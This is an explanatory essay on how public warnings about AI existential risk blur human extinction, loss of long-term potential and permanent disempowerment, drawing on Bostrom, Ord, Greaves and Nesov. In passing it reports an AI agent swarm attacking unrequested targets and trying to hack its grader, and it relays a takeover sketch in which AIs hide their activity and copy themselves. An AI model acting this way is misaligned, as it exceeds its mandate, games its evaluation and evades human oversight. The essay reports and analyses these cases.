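# How to communicate existential risk from AI: human extinction versus loss of long-term potential

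## What public warnings about AI say

Since 2023, AI researchers, company heads and campaigners have publicly warned that advanced artificial intelligence could be disastrous for all of humanity. They make two different claims. One is that AI could cause human extinction. The other is that humanity could permanently lose most of its long-term potential, perhaps because AI systems end up running the world while people go on living in it. Philosophers count both outcomes as existential catastrophes, and speakers often switch between them without saying so.

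Published warnings about AI often leave it unclear which outcome the speaker means, and they almost never indicate how likely the speaker thinks that outcome is.

### The terms behind the warnings

Superintelligence is an AI that outperforms the best humans at almost every mental task. Even the best chess program does not qualify, because the definition also covers science, persuasion, planning and programming. The *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) uses nearly the same definition and adds that many leading AI companies openly aim to build such a system in the coming decade.

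A misaligned AI has goals that go against what its developers intended, and it may pursue them very competently and without malice. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, gives a recent example in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). In July 2026, a swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) built by the rival company OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a firm that hosts AI models. Amodei writes that the agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that was grading their work. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small, but Amodei worries about an equally misaligned swarm with much greater abilities.

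In an AI takeover, misaligned AIs seize effectively all power from humans without their consent. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, has sketched how this might happen. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reprints the sketch. In it, AIs learn to hide what they are doing, copy themselves and make themselves more intelligent. They develop their own technology, until robot-run factories are building more factories and data centres, which cover the continents and crush humanity. Everyone dies in Soares's version, but the definition of a takeover doesn't require that, since people could lose all power and still be alive.

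### From "extinction" to "control"

The best-known early warning explicitly mentions extinction. On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and ranks that work alongside pandemics and nuclear war, according to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. The heads of three leading AI companies also signed, according to the forum post *Statement on AI Extinction*: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. In a preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the organisers wrote that people can find it hard to voice concerns about the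 most severe risks, and that they kept the statement short in the hope of opening up discussion.

This short sentence contains no estimate of how likely extinction is, no date and no cause. The signatories agreed only on a priority, so someone who put the chance of extinction at 1% could sign in good faith alongside someone who put it at 90%. The Center's press office then headed the release "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", which compares the size of the two dangers, although the signatories had compared only how much attention they deserve.

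Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares went much further in September 2025 with their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The "it" is superintelligence, and the claim applies only if somebody builds one with anything like today's methods and understanding of AI. The title treats everyone's death as certain in that case, which even people who worry about AI dispute. A sympathetic blog post from the following month, *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* (2025), explains the title as meaning that "probably everyone on the planet literally dies", where "probably" is the blogger's addition. A few lines later the post lists everyone dying and losing control over the future as two separate risks, a distinction that most of the public statements do not draw.

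The blogger was responding to the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit, released on October 22, 2025. It gathered almost 65,000 signatures, from people as far apart politically as Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's strategist, and Susan Rice, once Barack Obama's national security adviser. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support for it. The possible harms appear only in a context paragraph above that call, which ranges from economic obsolescence and disempowerment through lost freedoms to national security risks "and even potential human extinction". Extinction comes last, and it is hedged. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* presented the new statement as building on the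 2023 extinction statement. That is fair as history, but a signatory could have had any of the listed harms in mind.

The usual word in the warnings of 2026 is "control". The second edition of the International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026 by a large international group of experts with Bengio as chair, discusses loss of control, in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. The report is more a review of the evidence than a warning. It records disagreement among experts about how likely this outcome is and does not settle on a figure.

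Five months later, more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, including senior executives, signed a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They wrote that AI companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that there is "a real risk" of progress accelerating "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that a slowdown would need, but did not ask for a slowdown. The full text, which thezvi reprinted, contains no mention of extinction and no probabilities.

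Amodei signed that letter, and on September 12 he went beyond it in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models. His list of risks begins with "losing control of AI systems" and continues with cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption. He fears that within six to twelve months, a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers), perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He writes that the damage would keep increasing if AI grew more powerful without the necessary guardrails. He does not say in that passage how far it would go, so readers could imagine anything from a very expensive computer crime to human extinction.

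Eleven days later he spoke to the UN Security Council, which France had convened to discuss AI. He called AI, if managed poorly, "a risk to humanity as a whole", and Altman told the members "We could lose control of the future to AI"; The Free Press Journal's *AI Leaders Urge UN For Global Safeguards* (2026) quotes both remarks. In a longer quotation in indy100's *Sam Altman warns about the potential dangers of AI*, Altman explains that he means AI that moves so fast that people can no longer follow events "or intervene when needed". Bengio, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, spoke of "an unprecedented threat" and said that the companies themselves admit to "catastrophic risks". Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, told the council that the executives were warning of "disaster" befalling the world, which is a reasonable summary but leaves open whether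 anyone would survive.

| Warning | Who and when | Outcome named | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on extinction risk | Center for AI Safety and signatories, May 2023 | "extinction" | None |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Yudkowsky and Soares, September 2025 | Everyone dies, if anyone builds superintelligence | No number in the title, which has no hedge either |
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | Future of Life Institute and signatories, October 2025 | None in the demand itself; in the context paragraph, a range from obsolescence to "potential human extinction" | None |
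| International AI Safety Report | International expert group, February 2026 | Loss of control, among many other risks | No agreed figure; experts disagree |
| "Pacing the Frontier" | Over 1,200 AI company employees, July 2026 | AI progress that people can no longer "understand or control" | None; "a real risk" |
| *We Must Pace the Frontier* | Amodei, September 2026 | "losing control of AI systems", with misuse and economic disruption | None attached to the list of risks |
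| UN Security Council briefing | Amodei, Altman and Bengio, September 2026 | "a risk to humanity as a whole"; "lose control of the future"; "an unprecedented threat" | None in these remarks |

### What the wording leaves out

The last column is empty even though people in the field do give numbers. In his comments on "Pacing the Frontier", Soares objected to its mild first sentence, in which the signatories write that a better future with AI "is not guaranteed". He called that a way of phrasing a dispute among experts over whether AI has "a 2–20% chance or a 90%+ chance of destroying civilization". He added that if engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, it would be closed at once. His figures are his own summary of expert opinion, not a survey. They also refer to yet another outcome, the destruction of civilisation, which could still leave survivors.

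One reason for vague wording is that more people will sign it. Soares complained that the public will take the phrase "address emerging risks" to mean models that sometimes break out of their test environments, while many signatories will mean machines that could replace humanity. Mowshowitz agreed but defended the phrase, replying that it was "maximally ambiguous on purpose" so that people could support the request without endorsing any particular view of the danger. He thinks the letter was about as explicit as it could be with those names on it. He may well be right, but readers can't tell from the text what the signatories believe.

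Several of the speakers also want to avoid sounding like science fiction. Early in the year, Amodei (2026) had warned in *The Adolescence of Technology* against "doomerism", meaning both the belief that doom is inevitable and a quasi-religious way of thinking about AI risk. He wrote that some of the loudest voices of 2023 and 2024 had used off-putting language and called for extreme actions without the evidence to justify them. Altman told the Security Council that some of what AI developers have said sounds like the plot of a bad science-fiction film. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, objected there to all "fear-based narratives", according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026).

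Altman and Amodei both signed a warning about "extinction" in 2023, and both spoke mainly of control in 2026. The change in wording doesn't show that they have become less worried. Somebody else drafted the sentence they signed in 2023, whereas in 2026 they chose their own words for governments they hoped to persuade. "A risk to humanity as a whole" may well include extinction, and Amodei now calls for the whole industry to slow down, which suggests that he is still worried.

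Altman has continued to talk about control since then. In remarks reported on November 4, 2026, in EconoTimes' *Altman Says AI Training Requires an Extremely Strong Case for Human Control*, he said developers should defer training a model unless they can make an "extremely strong" case that humans will stay in control. He has also spoken more than once of two ways AI could go badly wrong, including in September, as reported by Scribner (2026) in *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most*. One is losing control of our future, and TechRadar's *'We can't get it back'* takes its title from his words about it. That phrase makes clear that the loss would be permanent, which "lose control of the future" does not. Without it, a listener might reasonably suppose that Altman meant a temporary loss, as when a country loses control of its borders or currency for a few years and recovers.

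### One forecast, two sentences

In September 2026, Anthropic researchers and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave two kinds of warning within days of each other. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* recounts that the researchers said AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that Amodei then published his essay about losing control. A newspaper reader can't tell whether they hold quite different forecasts or describe much the same forecast differently.

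Suppose two speakers agree that there is a 90% chance of an AI takeover, and that a takeover would have a 60% chance of killing everyone. They would then both put the chance of extinction at 54%, the chance that people survive under AIs they cannot remove from power at 36%, and the chance of no takeover at 10%.

The first speaker goes on television and says "we will all die". Her listeners conclude that she thinks extinction is close to certain, when she puts the chance only slightly above 50%. They hear nothing about the 36% chance she gives to people surviving without power. The second speaker says "we will lose control of the future". His listeners learn, correctly, that he thinks humans will probably not be in charge. Some picture a world run by a few technology companies, others a long political crisis, and few will guess that he thinks it more likely than not that everyone will be dead.

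## Extinction and existential catastrophe are different claims

Human extinction means that no humans are left alive. An existential catastrophe is an event that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of its long-term potential, which is the range of good futures still open to humanity and its descendants. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists this difference among distinctions that are arguably obvious but often overlooked.

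Philosophers have revised the definition of "existential catastrophe" several times since 2002. Under some versions, an event could kill every human and still not count as one.

### The definitions, from 2002 to 2023

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the concept of existential risk. His *Existential Risks* (2002) sorts dangers by how many people they affect (scope) and how badly (intensity). Scope can be personal, local or global, and intensity can be endurable or terminal. A stolen car is personal and endurable, while a genocide is local and terminal. Existential risks are global and terminal: the bad outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A terminal outcome need not be fatal, and Bostrom's examples for a single person are death, permanent severe brain injury and a lifetime prison sentence. A Nazi-style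 Reich that ruled for a decade would be endurable in this scheme, however horrible, because humanity could eventually recover. A 2008 version of the scheme, reproduced in Torres's *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* (2015), widened the scope to include every generation that could come to exist.

Bostrom named four kinds of existential disaster:

- In a bang, intelligent life from Earth goes extinct fairly suddenly.
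- In a crunch, human life continues but never develops into "posthumanity", a far more capable successor to human life as we know it.
- In a shriek, some form of posthumanity arrives but achieves only a sliver of what was possible and desirable.
- In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation gradually and irrevocably loses almost everything we value.

Badly programmed superintelligence appears in this list twice. As a bang, its goal leads it to annihilate humankind. In Bostrom's example, people ask it to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. As a shriek, it takes over and pursues its faulty goals, and Bostrom doesn't say whether anyone survives. The ambiguity in today's warnings about AI therefore goes back to the paper that introduced the concept of existential risk.

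*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) reworded the definition of an existential risk as one that threatens either the "premature extinction" of intelligent life that began on Earth or the permanent and "drastic" loss of its potential to develop in desirable ways. The word "premature" matters because humanity will die out eventually. Bostrom calls it an existential success if humanity makes good use of its time and dies out only with the heat death of the universe.

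He also replaced the four categories named after sounds with four classes based on whether and how humanity reaches technological maturity, meaning productivity and control over nature close to the highest level achievable. In the first, humanity goes extinct before reaching maturity. In the second, which he calls permanent stagnation, it survives but never gets there. In the third, flawed realisation, it reaches maturity in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed". In the fourth, it reaches maturity in good shape but ruins its prospects afterwards. Flawed realisation includes a future in which machines have replaced people and built a rich, capable civilisation, but nothing in it is conscious.

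Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean intelligent life that originated on Earth, whether or not it is biologically human. This definition is awkward for warnings about AI. If AIs killed everyone and went on to build an advanced but worthless civilisation, the disaster would count as "flawed realisation" in his scheme, not "human extinction", even though no humans would be left.

In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) began with the simplest definition of an existential catastrophe, an event that ends the existence of our descendants. They rejected it using an example in which a totalitarian regime takes over the world, uses mass surveillance to make rebellion impossible, and rules for thousands of years until a supervolcano kills everybody. Under the simple definition, the eruption is the catastrophe, but most of the damage was done when the regime took over,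 and something was bound to kill everyone eventually.

Bostrom's definition handles that case but has trouble with a regime that leaves a slight chance of escape. We should try to avoid such a regime, yet if humanity does escape, the loss wasn't permanent, as his definition requires. Cotton-Barratt and Ord therefore defined an existential catastrophe as an event that causes "the loss of a large fraction of expected value". Expected value is the average value of all possible futures, weighted by probability. On their definition, the regime's arrival is a catastrophe even if people later escape, and losing the last hope of escape would be a second one. A lucky escape would be an "existential eucatastrophe", an event that leaves much more expected value than there was before.

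In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord warned that humanity now has the power to destroy itself, "severing our entire future and everything we could become". He returned to defining existential catastrophe in terms of potential, but more briefly, as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. *The Precipice* describes three ways this could happen: humanity could go extinct, civilisation could collapse worldwide and never recover, or people could become locked into a dystopia. People remain alive in the last two, and none of the three requires the reader to have a view about posthumanity. *Are existential risks just about humanity*, a forum post about Ord's wording, points out that he didn't intend "humanity" to exclude the value of the environment, other animals or successors to humans.

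Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, regards Ord's definition as essentially equivalent to Bostrom's. She concludes that "potential" in both, properly understood, amounts to expected value, and that it is less confusing to define existential catastrophe by expected value directly. Potential can't be the value of the best future that remains possible, because hardly anything ever becomes strictly impossible. Even if humanity went extinct, a freak quantum fluctuation could in principle bring everyone back. A global dictatorship with a 1% chance of being overthrown also leaves the best future possible, yet we would still want to call it a catastrophe. Nor can potential be the value we would expect if humanity behaved as well as it could, because permanent dictatorships are so worrying precisely because people in them won't behave that way.

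By her preferred definition, the event must cause a permanent loss, and the loss must be a large fraction of humanity's expected value. In slightly simplified notation, an event C is an existential catastrophe if

E[V] − E[V if C] > α × (E[V] − E[V if X])

Here V is the value of the future, E[V] is its expected value as things stand, and X is the immediate, painless extinction of humanity. The bracket on the right is therefore the full expected value of humanity's future, and α is the fraction of it that an event must destroy to count as an existential catastrophe.

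Greaves uses "if C" to mean what would happen if C occurred, which can differ from what we would learn by hearing of C. Suppose people living under a dictatorship discover that AI technology has made the regime impossible to overthrow. The discovery is dreadful news, but the catastrophe happened when the dictators took over. Greaves adds "permanent" to rule out a brief horror followed by normal life, such as a sadist creating a vast number of people to torture and then dying.

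### Four hard cases

If extinction and lost potential are separate questions, there are four possible combinations. The table gives a case for each.

| | Most potential lost | Most potential kept |
|---|---|---|
| No humans left | Everyone lives well, but nobody has any more children | All humans die, but successors of great moral worth flourish |
| Humans survive | Humans keep the Solar System while AIs take the rest of the reachable universe | Ten thousand people survive a disaster and rebuild |

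In the Solar System case nobody has to die, and people might live in comfort for a billion years. Bostrom estimates that if the Earth can support a billion people for another billion years, it has room for 10¹⁶ more lives of a century each. One of his lower bounds for the whole reachable universe is 10³⁴ years of biological human life, or 10³² such lives, which is 10¹⁶ times as many. Even if the rest of the Solar System multiplied the Earth's total by a million, there would be a ten-billionth as many lives as there could have been.

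Whether this is an existential catastrophe also depends on what the AIs do with their share. The table assumes that they do nothing worthwhile. If they filled the galaxies with flourishing minds, Earth-originating intelligent life would have done very well, and the outcome would not be an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition.

If everyone stopped having children, humanity would go extinct within about a century without anyone being killed. Bostrom considered a version of this in 2002, in which humanity becomes "illuminated" and decides to stop reproducing. He thought it unlikely, and would count it as an existential disaster only if people were wrong to think it better not to exist. Someone who predicted "extinction" and meant this outcome would be using the word correctly, but almost every listener would misunderstand her.

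Human extinction might not be an existential catastrophe if worthy successors replaced us. Greaves writes that AI replacing humans as the dominant species need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, provided that the AIs were intelligent and sentient. Few people would object if our descendants changed gradually over many generations into something else. But if we simply add up the value of lives, it would not be an existential catastrophe even if the successors began by killing everyone, a conclusion many people will find monstrous. The eight billion people alive today are less than a millionth of the 10¹⁶ who could still live on Earth, so their deaths would barely affect the total.

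A disaster that left only ten thousand people would kill more than 99.999% of humanity. If the survivors are certain to rebuild, most of the potential remains, because Bostrom counts even a delay of several million years as "brief". If they have only a 20% chance of rebuilding, the disaster destroys about 80% of expected value. That is an existential catastrophe by Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition, even if the survivors do rebuild.

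Readers argued about a similar case in the LessWrong comments on *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*. One suggested that the eruption of the Toba supervolcano, which on one disputed theory reduced humanity to about a thousand breeding pairs, was a past existential catastrophe. A sceptic doubted, given the state of the world today, that most of the expected value had been lost. Someone replied that expected value always concerns the future, so what matters is how likely extinction was at the time. That reading of the definition is correct, but it implies that humanity may already have survived an existential catastrophe.

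### How much potential has to be lost

None of the definitions specifies exactly how much loss counts as an existential catastrophe. Bostrom requires the loss to be "drastic", and Cotton-Barratt and Ord require the loss of "a large fraction". Greaves suggests setting the threshold, α, at 90% but thinks 50% would also be reasonable. She accepts a vague number because the concept is vague too.

The choice of threshold can decide whether an AI takeover counts as an existential catastrophe. If immediate extinction has a value of 0 and the future currently has an expected value of 100, a takeover that left humanity a future worth 30 would be a loss of 70%. That would count at a threshold of 50% but not at 90%. A future worth 5 would be a loss of 95%, which would count at 90% but not at 99%. A future of permanent misery, worth −20, would be a loss of 120%, which is worse than extinction and would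 count at any threshold.

The result also depends on how worried the speaker already is, because the loss is measured as a fraction of the value she currently expects. Suppose two people agree that a future under AI rule would be worth 5 and a future without a takeover would be worth 100. The optimist puts the chance of a takeover at 10%, so her expected value today is 90.5, and a takeover would destroy 94% of it. The pessimist puts the chance at 90%, so her expected value is 14.5, and a takeover would destroy 66% of it. With α at 90%, the takeover is an existential catastrophe for the optimist but not for the pessimist, though they agree about what it would be like. Greaves herself notes that if a bad outcome is already almost certain, its arrival hardly lowers expected value and so does not count as a catastrophe. The formula is consistent, but it is poorly suited to explaining AI risk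 to the public.

Setting the threshold very high doesn't bring the term into line with ordinary speech either. If humanity lost 99% of the 10³² lives in Bostrom's estimate, 10³⁰ would remain, a hundred trillion times as many as the Earth alone could hold. A 90% threshold would class that future as an existential catastrophe. A threshold of 99.9999% would exclude it but would still include the comfortable billion years in the Solar System. The mismatch arises because most people judge a disaster by comparing the outcome with life today, whereas these definitions compare it with everything humanity might have achieved.

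### The argument for one term

There is nevertheless a serious reason for putting extinction and lost potential together. In outline, the argument runs:

1. Most of what humanity would lose by going extinct is its future.
2. Humanity can permanently lose nearly all of that future while people go on living.
3. Two events that permanently destroy nearly the same amount of value are about equally bad.
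4. People who decide which dangers to prevent need a single term for all the irreversible events that are about this bad.
5. So one term should cover both extinction and the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential.

The classic support for the opening premise is a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, which Bostrom quotes. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills 100%. He believed most people would see the greater difference between peace and the 99% war, but he thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because civilisation is only a few thousand years old and the Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion.

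The example of a permanent dictatorship supports the claim that humanity can survive and still lose its long-term potential. The claim that this loss would be as bad as extinction depends on assuming that value can be added up. Bostrom assumes, for simplicity, that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that a life's value doesn't depend on when it is lived or whether the person already exists.

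Nick Bostrom's 2002 paper "Existential Risks" notes that societies usually learn to manage dangers by trial and error, which is impossible if the first error is final. Like extinction, a dictatorship that could never be overthrown would leave no chance to correct the mistake, so both call for prevention.

I would not dismiss this as word-play, since somebody with a limited budget for preventing disasters does need to compare all of them.

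The argument gives much less support to using the term in public, where few listeners are making that comparison. Cotton-Barratt and Ord made a similar distinction in 2015. They called "existential risk" jargon and advised people to say "extinction risk" whenever that term would work.

Their advice is safe only when the speaker means extinction. In the earlier example, the chance of extinction was 54% and the chance of people surviving without power was 36%. Someone who counts both as existential catastrophes would put the existential risk at 90%. If she called that 90% the risk of "extinction", she would overstate her own estimate of extinction by 36 percentage points.

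### What "existential" ordinarily means

An existential threat to a country is one that could end its existence, and listeners will naturally understand an existential threat to humanity the same way. Greaves has some sympathy with the complaint that the broader use of the term is therefore misleading, but replies that the concept would need a definition even under a better name, and that it does concern the existence of something, namely a flourishing future. The first reply is sound, but making it means accepting the complaint about the word. The second is ingenious, but a listener who doesn't know the definition is unlikely to think of that meaning.

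Other critics find the term too narrow. *Endgame Philosophy*, the opening chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that Bostrom's scheme excludes genocide, slavery and world wars. It quotes his remark that even the worst catastrophes so far are "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life", and argues that those who commit genocide want to remove some ways of being human from the Earth, which would itself permanently limit humanity's potential. Bostrom does write that calling a risk endurable doesn't make it acceptable or less than very serious, and he classes genocide as terminal for its victims. Still, a people that has survived an attempt to exterminate it can rightly say that its existence was at stake.

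Not all philosophers who write about AI use Bostrom's definition. Vredenburgh's *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle* discusses work by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who count a threat as existential if it risks the extinction or partial extinction of humanity, or seriously threatens the autonomy of living people. Vredenburgh would add the risk of a world in which people's lives are, on average, unacceptably bad. By that standard, a disaster that killed half of humanity would count even if the survivors soon recovered, while never settling distant galaxies would not count if people kept their autonomy and lived well. Two experts could therefore expect the same future and still disagree about "existential risk from AI" because they define the term differently.

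### Killing people and limiting their future

Another objection is that being killed and failing to grow are different kinds of misfortune, however large the second may be. Murder wrongs a particular person by taking away a life she already has, but it is hard to name anyone who is comparably wronged if humanity never settles another galaxy.

The objection is most convincing for the milder forms of stagnation. One of Bostrom's examples is "plateauing", in which progress levels off, perhaps somewhat above today's level but far below technological maturity. People could live this way for hundreds of millions of years, healthier and richer than we are, and never suspect that an existential catastrophe had occurred. *Endgame Philosophy* argues that definitions like this make a glorious posthuman future obligatory and anything less a catastrophic failure.

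Defenders can point to Bostrom's comparison with a prison sentence. A prisoner who will never be released is alive, but we don't describe his situation as a missed opportunity for growth. The same goes for people under a permanent tyranny, or under AIs that control everything they do. They can also argue that two different harms may be equally serious, as blindness and paralysis might be.

The prison comparison fits tyranny but hardly fits the plateau, where people may be free and content. Equal seriousness is a reason to give two dangers the same priority, but not enough reason to describe them in the same words. Telling a parent that her children may be killed gives her very different information about the next twenty years than telling her that their descendants may never leave the Solar System.

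### The value of future people

The argument for using one term also relies on the value of people who don't exist yet, which philosophers dispute. Greaves sets out the main disagreements. If the goodness of the world is the sum of everyone's welfare, early extinction is enormously bad because it prevents a vast number of good lives. The implications are less clear on a "person-affecting" view, which, roughly, judges outcomes by how they affect particular people. Those who weigh suffering much more heavily than happiness may doubt that extinction would be bad at all, and some people think it would be good overall because of how humans treat other animals.

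Bostrom replies that many moral views support preventing existential catastrophes. The philosopher Robert Adams regards humanity's future as a vast shared project to which we owe some loyalty, and an existential catastrophe would end or stunt it. We may also have a duty to hand on what our ancestors left us. Even a person-affecting view could value cosmic resources if people alive today might live enormously long lives, because resources would then limit how much life each could have. Greaves adds that people who don't think extinction is enormously bad would probably still want a word for disasters such as a permanent worldwide dictatorship.

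These replies show that people with quite different moral views have reason to worry about existential catastrophes. They don't show that those people should find extinction and lost potential equally bad, and the case for a single term needs something close to that. Bostrom himself accepts that the degree of badness may vary substantially from one theory to another. (How bad members of the public judge extinction to be is a separate question, which psychologists have studied by experiment.)

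Someone who cares only about people already alive, and doesn't expect any of them to live for thousands of years, would consider an AI that killed eight billion people about as bad as anything could be. She would see almost no harm in an AI that left everyone safe and prosperous on Earth and kept the other galaxies for itself. Both outcomes can count as existential catastrophes, so if a speaker told her only that there was a 90% risk of existential catastrophe, she wouldn't know how worried to be.

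## Permanent disempowerment and what "p(doom)" counts

Permanent disempowerment is an outcome between extinction and a good future, in which humans survive but lose control of their future for good and get at most a tiny share of the resources they could have had. A person's p(doom), their stated probability that AI leads to disaster, depends heavily on whether they count this outcome as a disaster. Some people include it, others treat it as survival, and many don't say. Someone who expects permanent disempowerment could truthfully report a p(doom) of 20% to an audience that doesn't count it as doom and 98% to one that does.

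### Nesov's three levels

Vladimir Nesov, a regular contributor to the forum LessWrong, separates three outcomes in *Levels of Doom*: eutopia, disempowerment and extinction.

Eutopia requires that biological humans have the resources and freedom to become transhuman, meaning far more capable than anyone today, with no fixed limit on how much they can matter in the long run. Nobody has to change, and people who stay as they are keep a reasonable share of resources. If AIs cured every disease and made some people vastly more intelligent, but gave them only "purely ornamental roles", Nesov would not call the result eutopia.

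In disempowerment, people are alive but that kind of future is closed to them. Nesov writes of slight, moderate and strong disempowerment without drawing exact lines between them. He puts the reachable universe at about four billion galaxies. If, for example, AIs with no interest in human values took 10% of the galaxies and humanity's descendants got the rest, the disempowerment would be slight. If the descendants got 1%, which is still about 40 million galaxies, it would be moderate. If they got only the Solar System, it would be strong.

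If the AIs do nothing worthwhile with their share, the first case is not an existential catastrophe on the usual definitions, but the other two usually are. Yet most people would be delighted to hear that their descendants will own 40 million galaxies.

Nesov's *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that the strong form is likely if companies stay on their present course and soon build AIs that can advance technology without human help. A superintelligence would have no use for people, so it would have no reason to exploit them as farmers exploit animals. It could keep them alive and comfortable with a tiny fraction of its matter and computing power. Even a slight concern for human welfare, perhaps learned from the human writing it trained on, might therefore be enough to save them. Giving humanity a large part of the universe would mean giving up far more resources, and a slight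 concern wouldn't be enough for that.

A commenter called this equilibrium "very fragile" because AIs that cared a little less would let humanity die out, while AIs that cared a little more would share power. Nesov agreed that his argument requires AIs to care at least minimally, and he offers only tentative reasons to think they will.

His idea of survival is also unusual. In the same comments, he allows that a stingy superintelligence might let everyone now alive die, then recreate humanity later from genetic data and internet archives. He writes that this kills the people of today but preserves "the future of humanity". By the ordinary definition it would be human extinction, because no humans would be alive in the meantime. Few people would find the prospect of this kind of survival reassuring.

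Even ordinary survival can sound wonderful or terrible, depending on how it is described. Suppose that in 2100 eight billion people live long, comfortable lives on Earth, while AIs own everything else and will never let people overrule them. An AI company could truthfully say that humanity survives, and a critic could just as truthfully say that humanity is doomed to permanent disempowerment. *Levels of Doom* adds that many people today feel both disempowered and OK, so they may see little difference between this future and eutopia.

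### Losing control without a takeover

People could also lose power without any AI seizing it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a route that needs no violence. In outline:

1. Economies, governments and cultures need people to keep them running, which gives them a reason to serve human interests even when nobody forces them to.
2. AIs replace people in these roles, and that reason weakens.
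3. Where the system rewards results that people don't want, AIs may pursue those results more aggressively than people did.
4. Losses in one area spread to the others, because economic power shapes culture and politics, while cultural changes alter how people behave as voters and consumers.
5. Eventually people have no realistic way to win back their influence.

A government that depends on taxes from wages, for example, needs healthy, educated workers and has to worry about strikes. If nearly all its revenue came from AI companies, it could neglect most of its citizens and still pay its bills. This could happen even if its AIs carried out every order correctly.

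The paper counts the end of this process as an existential catastrophe. People would have handed over their power step by step, so it would not be an AI takeover in the usual sense. A forecast of AI takeover may therefore leave out most of what worries the forecaster. One commenter on the paper put the chance of gradual disempowerment, or of an extreme concentration of power and the loss of democracy, at about 40%, and of a direct takeover at about 10%.

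Better alignment techniques would not be enough to prevent this. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a commentary on the paper, divides the task into two phases. In Phase 1, people have to align AIs and prevent catastrophic misuse. In Phase 2, they have to keep control of a world in which AIs outcompete them at almost everything. Otherwise, they have to plan for a future they don't control and try to make it a good one, which the commentator thinks is possible but "super hard".

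Some people would welcome a peaceful AI takeover. A commenter in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, a discussion thread, pointed out that "AI takeover" brings to mind a violent revolution, but the term also covers a world where AIs gain legal rights and people hire them to run society fairly. The commenter thought this would be good, and regretted once writing about "disempowerment" without saying which kind they meant.

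In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales draws on philosophical work about power to distinguish several senses of the word. He concludes that AIs could disempower people in various ways, but that only extremely powerful AIs could do so in the most radical ways. He considers the case for expecting such AIs speculative. This is a reason for caution about Nesov's claim that strong disempowerment is the baseline, since his argument starts from extremely powerful AIs.

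### How 20% and 98% can describe one forecast

Nesov gives an example in which a speaker's p(doom) is 20% and her probability of existential catastrophe is 90–98%. The figures are consistent if she uses "doom" only for extinction. Out of 100 possible futures, humanity dies out in 20. In another 70 to 78, people survive but get only a tiny part of the universe, which is an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition. The remaining 2 to 10 turn out well, but a listener who hears "20%" will probably assume that 80 do.

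In the comments on *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, Nesov gave about 20% to extinction, perhaps 2% to eutopia, and perhaps 1% to futures in which AIs warp human life in ways that people would reject. That leaves 77% for permanent disempowerment. His p(doom) is therefore about 20% if doom means extinction, and about 98% if it means anything short of eutopia.

Nesov also discusses a real example, an interview in which Ben Mann of Anthropic put "x-risk" (existential risk) at 0–10%. If Mann meant extinction, many people would agree with him. If he meant existential risk as Bostrom defines it, he was at least 90% confident that humanity will keep most of its potential, which Nesov considers a relatively unusual claim.

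Nesov's readers interpreted p(doom) in other ways too. One took "doom" to mean any existential catastrophe that AI causes, which is much broader than extinction. This reader pointed out that p(doom) refers only to AI, so the same pair of numbers could come from someone who thinks that AI is fairly safe but that something else will probably ruin humanity's future. Another thought that "doom" could include a disaster that kills 10% of the population, in which case p(doom) could be higher than the probability of existential catastrophe.

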